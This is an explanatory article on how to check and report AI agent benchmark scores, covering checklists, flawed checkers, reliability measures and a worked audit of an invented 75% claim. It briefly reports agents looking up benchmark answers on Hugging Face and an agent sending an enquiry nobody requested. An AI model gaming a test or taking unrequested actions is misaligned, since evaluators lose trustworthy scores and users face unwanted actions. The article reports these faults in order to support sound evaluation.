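Even the model's name may not identify what was tested. Providers may replace a model without renaming it. Kapoor and colleagues also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers, could by default serve versions compressed to different degrees under one name. Reports also need to state the reasoning effort used. In most of Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy.

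### What a report should contain

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer the most detailed guide to checking a benchmark, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts:

- Task validity asks whether an agent can succeed if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Checks include clearing old data between tasks, hiding the answers and showing that each task can be solved.
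- Outcome validity asks whether a pass really means success. A state checker should accept every valid final state and notice unwanted changes elsewhere, and a model judge needs evidence of its accuracy.
- Reporting covers open data and code, protection against leaked answers, known faults and their estimated effect, statistical significance, and comparison with simple baselines.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some requests were impossible by design, and on these the checker passed any agent that left the database unchanged. Running a do-nothing agent takes little effort and would have exposed the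 fault.

Their estimate for OSWorld needs more caution. They found that website changes had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks, and that this lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the 46, so the estimate can be right only if the agent would have passed every one of them after repair.

The checklist also advises against relying on websites that keep changing. This is sound advice for a benchmark that should give the same result next year, but following it strictly would rule out live tests, which are the best evidence of readiness. Evaluators who run live tests should report the dates, the region, and which tasks failed because of the site.

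The checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks, so someone reporting an agent's score has to add the configuration: the exact model and agent program, reasoning effort, tools, step budget, number of tries, judge and excluded tasks. They should also report the cost of the run with the score. Saved trajectories are valuable too, because they reveal shortcuts that can't be seen from the score. Kapoor and colleagues read trajectories and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face.

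Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of readiness in four groups. Consistency is whether the agent gives similar results each time, and robustness is whether it copes with faults and small changes. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. They keep safety out of the overall average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster.

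In their tests of 15 models, reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose much more. Those tests used tool calls and general questions rather than graphical interfaces, but agents that work on screens show similar weaknesses. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to OSWorld's desktop, the number of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell by a net 20. In the phone tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of eleven models but the lowest score for recovering from a wrong turn. Averaging its success rate and recovery score would hide a weakness that matters to users.

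### Auditing a claim of 75%

Suppose a company announces that its browser agent "scores 75%", compared with a rival's 68%, and is ready for customers. The company and its answers below are invented.

| Question | Answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | 280 of Online-Mind2Web's 300, because sites blocked the other 20 | The agent passed 210 tasks, which is 75% of 280 but 70% of 300 |
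| How many tries? | Two per task, counting the better one | First tries passed 189 tasks, or 63% of 300 |
| Who judged? | A model. People checked 60 of its passes and 40 of its failures on first tries, and overturned 6 and 2 | The estimate falls to about 175 tasks, or 58% |
| How precise is that? | One first try per task, with a small human sample | The margin is roughly 7 points either way |
| Did the rival get the same budget? | No, 30 steps instead of 100 | The ranking is unsupported until both run with the same budget |
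| Did the agent do anything unwanted? | In one of the 60 passes checked, it sent an enquiry that nobody had asked for | The true rate could be as high as 9%, too high for unattended use |

The third row applies the human corrections to all the verdicts. About 170 of the 189 passes (90%) stand, and about five of the 91 failures (5%) become passes, for a total of about 175. A claim about customers should count blocked sites as failures, because customers would probably meet the same blocks. A claim about the agent's ability on sites it can reach should exclude them, which gives 175 of 280, or about 62%.

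The company could instead report that this version completed an estimated 58% of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks on the first try (95% interval 51% to 65%). It would also state that the estimate applies to the dates and region of the test, that the agent was limited to 100 steps per task, and that blocked sites counted as failures.
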